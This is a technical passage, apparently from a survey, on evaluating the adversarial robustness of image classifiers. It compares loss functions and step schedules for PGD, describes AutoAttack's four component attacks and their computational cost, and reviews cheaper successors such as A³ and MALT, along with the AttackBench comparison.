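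Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects PGD, using a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images at a radius of 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

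This network has 81.30% clean accuracy on the full test set. PGD on cross-entropy left 78.94% at all three step sizes that Croce and Hein tried, with and without momentum, because step size hardly matters when the gradient is zero. AutoAttack left 40.22%. For the same network with a different step schedule, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* that plain cross-entropy left 79.12% accuracy and cross-entropy on rescaled logits left 40.15%.

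Making the logits larger can also strengthen an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) tests a defence that gives some training images more weight than others and had looked robust under ordinary PGD. Multiplying its logits by 10 before computing the loss made PGD stronger. The paper attributes this to a stronger gradient, but the gradient's direction changes too. When all the logits are close together, the wrong classes have similar probabilities and the gradient points towards all of them. Multiplying by 10 makes it point mainly towards the most likely wrong class. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022), multiplying the logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 markedly changed a model's accuracy under PGD.

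### Losses built from differences between logits

Carlini and Wagner compared several losses in 2016 and got their best results with what people now call the margin loss or CW loss:

CW = max over i ≠ y of z_i, minus z_y

The margin loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class, so it is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. No single value of cross-entropy separates correct from incorrect predictions in this way.

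Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides this lead by another difference between logits:

DLR = (max over i ≠ y of z_i, minus z_y) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_π1 is the largest logit and z_π3 the third largest. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero.

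In this example, an image's true class has a logit of 5, two wrong classes have logits of 3 and 1, and the other seven have logits of 0. The table gives the three losses for these logits and for the same logits multiplied by ten.

| Loss | Logits 5, 3, 1, 0, … | Logits 50, 30, 10, 0, … |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.183 | 0.000000002 |
| CW | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In single precision, the second cross-entropy value is exactly zero. The part of the gradient that favours the runner-up shrinks by a factor of about five million, and multiplying the logits by another ten would reduce it to zero. The CW gradient becomes ten times larger, but its signs stay the same, so PGD takes the same steps as before unless the scale is extreme. The DLR gradient doesn't change.

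The drawback of DLR's invariance is that the attack can increase this loss without getting any closer to an error. In the example, lowering the third logit from 1 to 0 raises DLR from −0.5 to −0.4, even though the true class still leads by 2.

Cross-entropy also has an advantage over the other two losses against defences whose output varies from run to run. An attack that barely succeeds once against such a defence may fail the next time, but maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the true class after the label has changed. Croce and Hein's attack did better with cross-entropy than with DLR against each of nine such CIFAR-10 models and settings.

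### One target class at a time

All three losses can lead an attack towards the wrong class that is easiest to approach, even if the attack can't overtake the true class there. Suppose an attacker may change a single pixel value by d levels, between −8 and 8, and two wrong classes trail the true class as follows:

- class A: z_A − z_y = −3 + 0.25d
- class B: z_B − z_y = −9 − 1.25d

Class A starts closer to the correct class, but its score is still 1 below the correct class's at d = 8. Class B starts far behind but is ahead of the correct class by 1 at d = −8, so an adversarial example exists. The CW loss uses whichever of the two classes has the higher score, which is A for every d above −4. An attack from the original image therefore moves to d = 8 and stops there with the label unchanged. A random start reaches the adversarial example only if it falls between −8 and −4, which happens a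 quarter of the time. Five random starts would all miss it in 24% of cases.

A targeted loss removes the competition between classes. If the attack maximises z_B − z_y alone, it moves to d = −8 from any starting point and succeeds. An attacker who doesn't know which class will work can try each in turn.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) introduced the MultiTargeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. It gives every restart a different target class. They proved that it always finds the worst case for a linear model if it has at least one restart per wrong class. The gap between two logits of a linear model is itself linear, so it has no lower peaks where an attack could get stuck. An untargeted loss takes the maximum of several such gaps, or a smooth version of the maximum, and can have several peaks.

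They also drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an error existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found it 96.16% of the time, and MultiTargeted always did. Ordinary PGD always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. More robust classifiers have fewer reachable wrong classes, so untargeted attacks should do relatively worse on them.

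The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better. Using targets still helped in practice. MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of Mądry's released CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%, about the same as the 44.04% that AutoAttack later reached.

For DLR, Croce and Hein had to change the denominator again. If the target is the class with the third-largest logit, the original ratio is always −1, so the targeted version uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits:

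Targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

They then ran Auto-PGD with untargeted DLR from five starting points and with targeted DLR once for each of nine target classes. The targeted attack left lower accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Switching from the untargeted to the targeted attack lowered accuracy from 46.03% to 44.28% on Mądry's network and from 48.41% to 35.93% on a network by Kim and Wang (2020). Nine runs compute almost twice as many gradients as five, which may explain some of the small gains but is unlikely to explain a 12-point drop. On MNIST the untargeted attack usually did better.

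### What changes with a hundred classes

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 99 on CIFAR-100. Attacking all 99 with 100 steps each would take 9,900 gradients per image, so evaluators have to choose which classes to target. Croce and Hein target the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.

The example with classes A and B shows how this could go wrong, because the reachable class was the one further behind. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) therefore ranks classes by their logit gap divided by the length of the gradient of that gap. The paper describes the gap as a distance and the gradient's length as a speed. A class that trails by 3 logits and gains 2 per unit of change needs 1.5 units to catch up, whereas one that trails by 2 and gains 1 needs 2 units. The paper proves that this ranking is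 correct for linear models under the l2 norm. Under an l-infinity limit, the exact speed for a linear model would be the l1 norm of the gradient.

One attack scores up to 100 candidate classes, using one gradient for each, and then runs Auto-PGD on the best nine. Against four robust CIFAR-100 networks at 8/255, it left accuracy between 0 and 0.07 percentage points lower than AutoAttack did, a difference of at most about seven images in 10,000. Classes outside the nine with the highest logits sometimes matter, but choosing those nine misses very little on these networks.

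A large number of classes also weakens untargeted cross-entropy. Suppose the true class has a logit of 5, the runner-up 3 and all the others 0. With ten classes, the runner-up gets 72% of the gradient's weight on wrong classes. With a hundred classes it gets 17%, because the other 98 classes are each unlikely but together get most of the weight.

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran PGD with several losses on ten CIFAR-10 and eight CIFAR-100 networks from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. Replacing cross-entropy with the CW loss lowered accuracy by an average of 2.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100, even though the CIFAR-100 networks were much less accurate to begin with.

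### Auto-PGD

No fixed step size suits every network, so Auto-PGD begins with long steps and shortens them when progress stalls. For N iterations at radius ε, it works like this:

1. Set the step size to 2ε, the full width of the box.
2. Take a sign-gradient step, clip the result, and combine it with the previous move, giving the new step a weight of 0.75 and the old move 0.25. The very first step has no earlier move to add.
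3. Record the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size.
5. After halving it, continue from the recorded best image instead of the current one.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the N iterations. Each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of N, down to a minimum of 6% of N. With N = 100, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

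Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. Between iterations 22 and 41, for instance, the loss has to rise in at least 15 of the 19 steps to pass this test. The second is that the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. The second condition catches cycles in which many small rises alternate with a few large falls, which would pass the 75% test.

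At a radius of 8/255, an attack that halves its step at every checkpoint up to iteration 93 shrinks the step from 16 levels to an eighth of a level. It can then settle on a peak inside the box that a fixed step of 2 levels keeps overshooting.

On the two-pixel loss used earlier, 3a + b − 0.4ab, with a radius of 8, plain PGD with a step size of 16 alternates between (8, 8) and (−8, −8) forever. Auto-PGD starts at (0, 0) with the same step size and moves to (8, 8), (−2, −2), (3, 3), (8, −4) and then (8, −8), where the loss is highest within the box. Momentum breaks the cycle, so Auto-PGD reaches this maximum in five steps, before any checkpoint.

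Croce and Hein fixed all these constants, so the user chooses only N, the loss and the number of restarts. Because the checkpoints are fractions of N, a longer run explores for longer. They ran Auto-PGD for 25 to 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks from Mądry's group and from the TRADES paper. The loss rose more slowly in the longer runs but ended higher. At every number of iterations tested, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD did with any of seven fixed step sizes.

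### The comparison over 43 networks

Croce and Hein then compared the losses and step rules on 43 networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks: 31 for CIFAR-10, 2 for CIFAR-100, 9 for MNIST and 1 for ImageNet. Every attack used 100 iterations and five starts. The table gives the average robust accuracy over all 43 networks for Auto-PGD and for the best fixed-step setting.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
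|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, α = ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowers the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while changing the step rule lowers it by 0.8 points with cross-entropy, 1.0 with CW and 1.9 with DLR.

Five networks account for 88% of the total difference between cross-entropy and CW. One is a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues (2020) trained without adversarial training. PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 left it with 85.72% accuracy using cross-entropy but 0.53% using CW. On the other 38 networks, switching to CW lowers accuracy by 0.6 points on average. Cross-entropy was the stronger choice on 11 of the 31 CIFAR-10 networks, including Mądry's released network, where it left 44.81% accuracy, compared with 45.77% for CW and 46.30% for DLR. The average difference is large because cross-entropy occasionally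 fails completely, and an evaluator can't tell in advance which networks it will fail on.

Another reason to choose DLR over CW is that it carries less risk of a very poor result. When the best result for each loss is compared on each network, CW was at most 5 points better than DLR but up to 21 points worse.

Auto-PGD beat all six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR. This is a demanding comparison because Auto-PGD had to beat the best fixed-step version for each network.

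The clearest exceptions were networks on which PGD with a fixed step of 2ε reduced accuracy more than Auto-PGD did. On a CIFAR-10 network by Zhang and Wang (2019), accuracy was 67.38% after PGD on cross-entropy with a step of ε/10, 66.79% with ε/4 and 57.31% with 2ε, compared with 62.03% after Auto-PGD.

Croce and Hein suggest that the fixed 2ε step acts as an informed random search on such networks, and its mechanics support this. If no derivative is zero, a sign step of 2ε followed by clipping lands on a corner of the box from any point inside it, so 100 steps can try up to 100 corners. Auto-PGD starts with the same step size, but on a jagged surface the loss seldom rises in three steps out of four, so it starts halving the step size at iteration 22 and searches a smaller and smaller area. Its momentum also shortens the steps. Adding momentum to the fixed 2ε step on the same network raised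 accuracy under attack from 57.31% to 61.15%, close to Auto-PGD's figure.

A fixed 2ε step is still not a good way to evaluate these networks. AutoAttack reduced the Zhang and Wang network's accuracy to 36.64%, about 20 points below the lowest accuracy that any version of PGD achieved with cross-entropy.

### Newer losses and schedules

No single loss works best in every case, so Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, switch between losses during one run. Their attack did better than PGD with any one of the losses on all 25 robust networks they tried, 21 of them for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It also visited points further apart in the box, which fits the idea that switching losses can move the attack away from a point where one loss alone would leave it stuck.

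Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits. Their earlier loss, MIFPE, divides all the logits by the gap between the two largest, treating that gap as a constant when taking the gradient, so making every logit ten times as large doesn't change the loss. The 2025 version also multiplies the divided logits by a factor t, recalculated at every step to make the useful part of the gradient as large as possible compared with the rounding error. For the logits 5, 3, 1, 0 and so on, the best t is about 1.05, close to MIFPE's fixed value of 1. The measured gain over MIFPE is also small. On a large CIFAR-10 network, accuracy after 100 attack steps was 67.96% with cross-entropy, 65.96% with MIFPE and 65.95% with the new version.

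Yu and colleagues attribute the whole improvement over cross-entropy to rounding error. This is convincing for Atzmon's network, where the gradients were zero, but less so for ordinary robust networks, whose predictions tend to be much less confident. Rescaling also changes the relative weight of each wrong class in the gradient, which could explain a gain of two points without any rounding error.

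Xie and colleagues use the CW loss with probabilities in place of logits, p_max − p_y, where p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two gradients, one that lowers the probability of the true class and one that raises the probability of the most likely wrong class. Their full attack, PMA, uses only one of the two probabilities for the first 25 of its 100 steps, then uses the difference. The table gives their results for the most robust network on each leaderboard, with 100 steps per attack.

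| PGD with | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.98% | 48.19% |
| DLR | 72.03% | 43.93% |
| CW | 71.94% | 43.90% |
| Probability margin | 71.76% | 43.66% |
| MIFPE | 71.25% | 43.03% |
| Alternating losses | 71.15% | 43.00% |
| PMA | 71.10% | 42.83% |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing cross-entropy with another loss, and the last three attacks are within 0.2 points of each other on both datasets. Replacing PGD with Auto-PGD made far less difference. With cross-entropy, it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.15 points on the ten CIFAR-10 networks and 0.06 points on the eight CIFAR-100 networks. All these networks came from the top of a leaderboard, so the comparison includes none of the unusual defences against which cross-entropy attacks fail. Attacks using the probability margin would probably fail against those defences too, because that loss is also flat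 when p_y is close to 1.

For the step size, both Xie and colleagues and Yu and colleagues use a cosine schedule, which is simpler than Auto-PGD's. At step k of K the step size is

α_k = ε·(1 + cos(πk/K))

Under this schedule, the step size starts at 2ε, reaches ε halfway and ends near zero, regardless of the attack's progress. PMA runs the schedule once in each of its two stages. Like Auto-PGD, the schedule moves from long steps to short ones, which may be why the two rules give such similar results.

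*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) returns to the fixed step size and uses its main weakness, cycling, to save time. Each step of plain PGD depends only on the current image, so if the attack returns to an earlier image, it will repeat the same loop until its steps run out. Stopping at that point saves computation without changing the attack's strength. This works only if the step size stays constant.

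Auto-PGD is still widely used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) evaluates its defence with it, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses it to produce the perturbed images for training. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts the attack from 100 iterations to 40 and tests only a quarter of the images. This moves the first checkpoint from iteration 22 to iteration 9, so the cut weakens Auto-PGD less than it would weaken an attack with a fixed schedule, though a shorter attack can still miss errors.

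Many papers still report fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy. *CARD* (2026), a paper on training small robust networks to imitate large ones, reports several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 models, including PGD on cross-entropy and on the CW loss, both with 20 steps of size 2/255. One adversarially trained network kept 51.53% accuracy with cross-entropy, 50.57% with the CW loss and 48.04% under AutoAttack. Another kept 49.23%, 47.70% and 45.11%. Switching from cross-entropy to the CW loss closed about 28% of the gap to AutoAttack on the first network and 37% on the second, with the same number of gradient computations.

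## How attacks are compared: AutoAttack and tests at equal cost

In the *CARD* results, each PGD attack computed 20 gradients per image. AutoAttack, which can compute 1,900 gradients per image, left the same networks with 2.5 to 4.1 points less accuracy than PGD did. These figures alone can't show whether the difference comes from a better search method or only from more computation.

A fair comparison of two attacks uses the same network weights, test images, radius, and number of forward and backward passes through the network. Changing any one of these can shift accuracy by more than the difference between the attacks. Two networks that Mądry and colleagues trained by the same recipe differed in accuracy by more than a percentage point under 20-step PGD. When accuracy is near 50%, an estimate from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Halving the radius to 4/255 raised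 the accuracy of Redgrave and Czajka's robust CIFAR-10 network by 21 points.

Papers that propose attacks often break these rules. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, complain that each new attack beats earlier ones in tests that use different models, settings and numbers of passes. Limiting the number of steps doesn't solve this, because one attack can use more passes per step than another.

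### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a test that anyone can run without tuning. It applies four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD, which sets its own step sizes, on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. The targeted version of FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, with 100 steps for each of the same nine classes.
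4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries, each of which is one forward pass.

All settings stay the same for every network and dataset. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly before the attack and all four attacks fail.

FAB searches for the nearest adversarial example, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within the l-infinity limit. At the current image, FAB computes the gap between the logits of the true class and the target class, and the gradient of that gap. If the network were linear, the images with equal logits for the two classes would form a flat surface. FAB moves to the nearest point on that surface with valid pixel values. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* gives the l-infinity distance to the surface as the gap divided by the l1 norm of the gradient. With a gap of 2 and an l1 norm of 100, every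 pixel value moves by 0.02, or about 5 levels. The signs of the gradient set the direction of this step, and the gap and the l1 norm set its length, so FAB needs no step size. Each step also pulls the image towards the original. Once the network misclassifies the image, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back to the original and continues searching for a closer adversarial example. At the end, it uses three forward passes to refine the closest one it found.

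In the two-pixel example, suppose the label changes once the loss 3a + b − 0.4ab reaches 6. Without its small deliberate overshoot, FAB would move from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) and then to about (1.8, 1.8). The nearest error is 1.84 levels away. A single run of FAB estimates each image's distance to the nearest error, and these distances give an estimate of the accuracy at every radius. FAB also works on networks whose large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

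Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, uses no gradients. It picks a random square in the image, shifts each colour channel inside it to one end of the allowed range, and runs the network. It keeps the change only if the score of the true class falls relative to the others, then tries another square. The squares start at about 80% of the image and shrink during the search. Because the attack needs only the network's outputs, it can find errors where gradients are missing or misleading, as long as the outputs still show whether a change helped.

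The table gives each network's accuracy when each part is run alone, from Croce and Hein's evaluation. All the networks except the last two are for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's released network | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
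| Kim and Wang | 91.51% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Hendrycks, CIFAR-100 | 59.23% | 33.02% | 28.48% | 28.74% | 34.26% | 28.42% |
| Rice, CIFAR-100 | 53.83% | 20.57% | 18.98% | 19.24% | 23.57% | 18.95% |

On Mądry's network and the two CIFAR-100 networks, targeted Auto-PGD alone would have produced nearly the same result as the full set of attacks. Square Attack is much weaker on these networks. On Mądry's, it found fewer errors with 5,000 queries than ordinary PGD found in 20 steps.

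The other rows show why AutoAttack needs several parts. On Atzmon's network, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy hardly works, but FAB and even Square Attack do. Xiao's network computes a function with jumps in it, so its gradients are unreliable. FAB found no adversarial examples on that network, and Square Attack beat both versions of Auto-PGD by a wide margin. Across all the networks Croce and Hein tested, targeted Auto-PGD was never more than 12 points behind the best part. FAB was up to 59 points behind, Square Attack up to 70, and Auto-PGD on cross-entropy up to 89.

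### Counting the passes

A forward pass gives the logits and a backward pass gives the gradient. Melamed and colleagues count the two as the same amount of computation, which is reasonable here because an attack doesn't need the derivatives with respect to the weights. The AutoAttack figures below are theirs. The figures for FGSM and PGD follow from the definitions of those attacks and leave out the last forward pass, which only checks the label.

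| Attack on one image | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| PGD-20 | 20 | 20 |
| PGD-50-10 | 500 | 500 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, nine targets | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, nine targets | 900 | 1,827 |
| Square Attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| AutoAttack in total | 1,900 | 7,827 |

The gradient-based parts of AutoAttack compute almost four times as many gradients as PGD-50-10 and 95 times as many as PGD-20, so PGD-20 would need 95 starting points to match them. FAB uses twice as many forward passes as backward ones because it also checks after each move whether the label has changed. Square Attack accounts for just over half of all AutoAttack's passes.

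These counts are maximums. AutoAttack drops an image as soon as one part succeeds, so an image takes at most 200 passes if the first part succeeds and 9,727 if every part fails. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured the average number of passes on samples of 1,000 images. CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies of 0%, 51.0% and 67.8% at 8/255 took 195, 5,074 and 6,691 passes respectively. The last two averages are close to 9,727 multiplied by the robust accuracy, so AutoAttack takes longest on the most robust networks.

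Some researchers shorten AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB and uses fewer steps and images. The table above suggests that leaving out FAB makes little difference on an ordinary adversarially trained network. But a shortened version is no longer the standard test, and readers can't tell which version a paper used if it says only "AutoAttack".

### The 2020 evaluation

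Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Of these classifiers, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same image. Under AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 had lower accuracy than their papers reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight.

Those totals include other datasets and l2 limits. For the 28 CIFAR-10 networks attacked at 8/255 or 0.031, the median drop in accuracy was about 4 points, and ten networks lost more than 10. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.42% on one of the two CIFAR-100 networks and from 28.1% to 18.95% on the other. Some papers had reported accuracy on only part of the test set, which could explain some of the small drops but not the large ones.

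The exception was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Qin and colleagues. Their paper reported 52.81% accuracy under attack, and the figure under AutoAttack was 52.84%, a difference of three images. They used a variant of PGD with 200 steps from each of 180 starting points, or 36,000 gradients per image, about 19 times as many as AutoAttack. So a well-chosen PGD attack with enough computation can give nearly the same result. Lack of computing time does not explain why most of the other papers used weaker attacks, since Croce and Hein say that AutoAttack's budget is similar to the average budget of the original evaluations.

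Defences with random components needed a modified version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein made Auto-PGD untargeted and averaged 20 gradients for each step. They also made Square Attack average 20 forward passes before accepting a change. Accuracy under attack was below the published figure in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven of them. For one CIFAR-10 defence, it fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

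For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the gap between PGD-20 on cross-entropy and AutoAttack is usually about 3 or 4 points. It is 3.0 points on Mądry's released network, and 3.5 and 4.1 on the two *CARD* networks. A better loss and a few restarts close most of this gap. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran PGD on the margin loss with 25 steps from each of four starting points. The median gap to AutoAttack was 1.1 points over 35 CIFAR-10 networks and 1.3 points over 12 CIFAR-100 networks. This version of PGD computes 100 gradients, about a nineteenth of AutoAttack's maximum.

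The median does not show how far off PGD was on a few networks. On 30 of the 35 CIFAR-10 networks, PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was within 3 points of AutoAttack's, but on four others it was 18, 22, 30 and 51 points too high. An evaluator who used only this PGD attack would usually have been nearly right, but would occasionally have ranked a broken defence among the best.

### Cheaper and stronger successors

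Liu and colleagues' Adaptive Auto Attack (A³) saves computation by choosing better starting points and stopping work on images that look hard to break.

For its starting points, A³ builds on an earlier method that gives each logit a random weight and takes a few steps to increase the weighted sum. Liu and colleagues ran that method against 11 robust networks and found that, on each network, the weights that led to successful attacks tended to have particular signs for the true class and for the wrong class that the attack reached. A³ records these signs during its first run and uses them to choose later starting points. On some networks, the successful starts had raised the logit of the true class, the opposite of what one would expect, and Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in those cases.

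Before each restart, A³ also ranks the images by their margin loss and sets aside those furthest from an error. The share it sets aside grows by 10 percentage points per restart up to 90%, and then more slowly to 97%. The remaining images get longer runs, up to 50 steps. The images set aside count as robust, so the estimate of robust accuracy is too high if further attack would have caused an error on any of them. Accuracy was lower under A³ than under AutoAttack on all 47 CIFAR networks, by about 0.1 points on average. A³ used 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes.

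A³ uses fewer forward passes partly because it leaves out Square Attack. Without Square Attack, AutoAttack would need 2,827 forward passes instead of 7,827. The 5.4-fold reduction in backward passes is a better measure of how much A³ improves the use of gradients.

MALT, by Melamed and colleagues, keeps Auto-PGD and chooses the nine target classes by how quickly each one's score can reach that of the true class. It needs at most 1,000 backward and 900 forward passes, about a fifth of AutoAttack's total. On CIFAR-100 the measured speed-up was smaller, between 3.4 and 3.9 times, because AutoAttack breaks many images early and skips its remaining attacks on them. MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke.

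Scionis and colleagues let the user choose the number of passes instead. They start with a pool of attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest perturbation. A program repeatedly adds whichever attack, or longer run of an attack, brings the largest improvement per pass, until it reaches a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes. They chose the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, eight of them for CIFAR-10. With 12,000 passes at 8/255, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on five of those eight and came within 0.5 points of it on the other three.

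The table compares these attacks with AutoAttack on individual networks. It gives savings in running time for MALT and in total passes for the others.

| Network | AutoAttack | Successor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, large, CIFAR-10 | 65.88% | A³: 65.78% | 9.6 times |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.08% | A³: 53.01% | 9.7 times |
| Zhang and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 36.62% | A³: 36.31% | 2.3 times |
| Wang, CIFAR-10 | 67.8% | Scionis, 4,000 passes: 67.8% | 1.7 times |
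| Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | Scionis, 4,000 passes: 51.6% | 1.3 times |
| Gowal, large, CIFAR-100 | 36.88% | A³: 36.86% | 9.8 times |
| Gowal, large, CIFAR-100 | 36.88% | MALT: 36.81% | 3.4 times |
| Wang, large, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | MALT: 42.66% | 3.9 times |

A³ needs by far the least computation of these, though it saved much less on Zhang and Wang's network, where fixed-step PGD also gave erratic results. Scionis and colleagues' savings look modest, but each of their runs covers every radius, while AutoAttack must be rerun for each one. On a network that is easy to attack, AutoAttack uses 195 passes, far fewer than a fixed budget of 4,000.

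They also suggest a shortcut for comparing defences. More passes can only lower a measured accuracy, so if a new defence has lower accuracy after 4,000 passes than an established one had after 12,000, an evaluator can reject it at once. This doesn't prove the new defence is weaker, because a stronger attack might lower the established defence's accuracy even further.

All three successors rely entirely on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool can't properly test defences that hide or break the gradient. So none of the three fully replaces Square Attack, even if Square Attack contributes almost nothing on most networks.

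### Ranking attacks at equal cost

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks. Their program wraps the network and counts every forward and backward pass. It stops each attack after 2,000 passes and keeps the best image found by then, even if the attack would have returned a worse one. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, using the full test set, and on four ImageNet networks.

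The score doesn't depend on a single radius. For each attack, they plot the network's accuracy against the radius and measure the area under the curve. A stronger attack has a smaller area. They then build a reference curve from the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. With ρ for the clean accuracy and ε_0 for the radius at which the reference curve reaches zero, the score is

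optimality = (ρ·ε_0 − area of the attack) / (ρ·ε_0 − area of the reference)

An attack that never succeeds below ε_0 scores 0, and one that matches the reference on every image scores 1. For example, if ρ = 0.9 and ε_0 = 0.05, their product is 0.045, so an attack with an area of 0.018 against a reference of 0.015 scores (0.045 − 0.018)/(0.045 − 0.015) = 0.9. Attacks such as PGD need a radius as input, so the program searches for the smallest one at which they succeed. The passes used in this search count towards the 2,000.

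Under the l-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored highest at 97.6%, followed by the untargeted version at 97.5% and the 2016 basic iterative method at 94.6%. With the same limit on passes, progress since 2016 is therefore smaller than it appears in published comparisons, at least for these five networks. FGSM scored 62.9%, but it used only about 60 of its 2,000 allowed passes. No attack that ranked first under any norm used a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, which supports combining several.

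The choice of software mattered more than the choice among the leading attacks. Auto-PGD in the ART library scored 77.5%, 20 points below the original code. By default, ART starts the attack from five random points and the original starts from one, so ART's version used up its passes before it had tried small enough radii. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) adds that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. A paper that reports "Auto-PGD" should therefore name the library and its settings.

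Attacks that use the same number of passes can also take different amounts of time. In AttackBench, the original Auto-PGD code took about 710 seconds for 1,530 passes per image, while one implementation of PGD took 282 seconds for 1,990.

The optimality score is also limited because its reference comes from the same pool of attacks. If those attacks all miss the same adversarial examples, an attack can score close to 100% and still be far from the true worst case.

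### Whether fractions of a point matter

A³ and MALT improve on AutoAttack by amounts such as 0.10 or 0.01 percentage points, and 0.01 points is one image in a test set of 10,000. If the attacks use the same network and images, each extra success is a real adversarial example and corrects the measured accuracy. But Auto-PGD starts from a random point, so two runs of the same attack also succeed on slightly different sets of images. Melamed and colleagues allowed for this by counting an extra image as a gain for MALT only if the attack had used a target class outside the nine that AutoAttack tries.

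Such gains hardly affect conclusions about a defence. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 0.5 points on the full test set and 1 point on a quarter of it. A³ lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 0.46 points on every CIFAR-10 network, so the ranking changes only where two defences are almost tied. In Scionis and colleagues' sample of 1,000 images, two of the best CIFAR-10 networks both had 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a different result on one image would have separated them.

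Close agreement between attacks, such as between AutoAttack and MultiTargeted on Mądry's released network, is more useful as a sign that few errors remain to be found. Proofs check this more directly, and on a network that Melis and colleagues trained to make proofs easier, AutoAttack missed errors on at most 0.86% of the images. It may miss more on other networks, since few defences use this kind of training.

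An attack's rare, large failures matter much more than small differences on typical networks. The PGD attack that Liu and colleagues ran was about 1 point weaker than AutoAttack on a typical network, which is too small a gap to decide between defences. But it was off by 18 to 51 points on four networks, which would have changed the conclusion. An attack's worst result over many different defences is therefore a better guide to its value than its average.

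### Whether a defence can be fitted to AutoAttack

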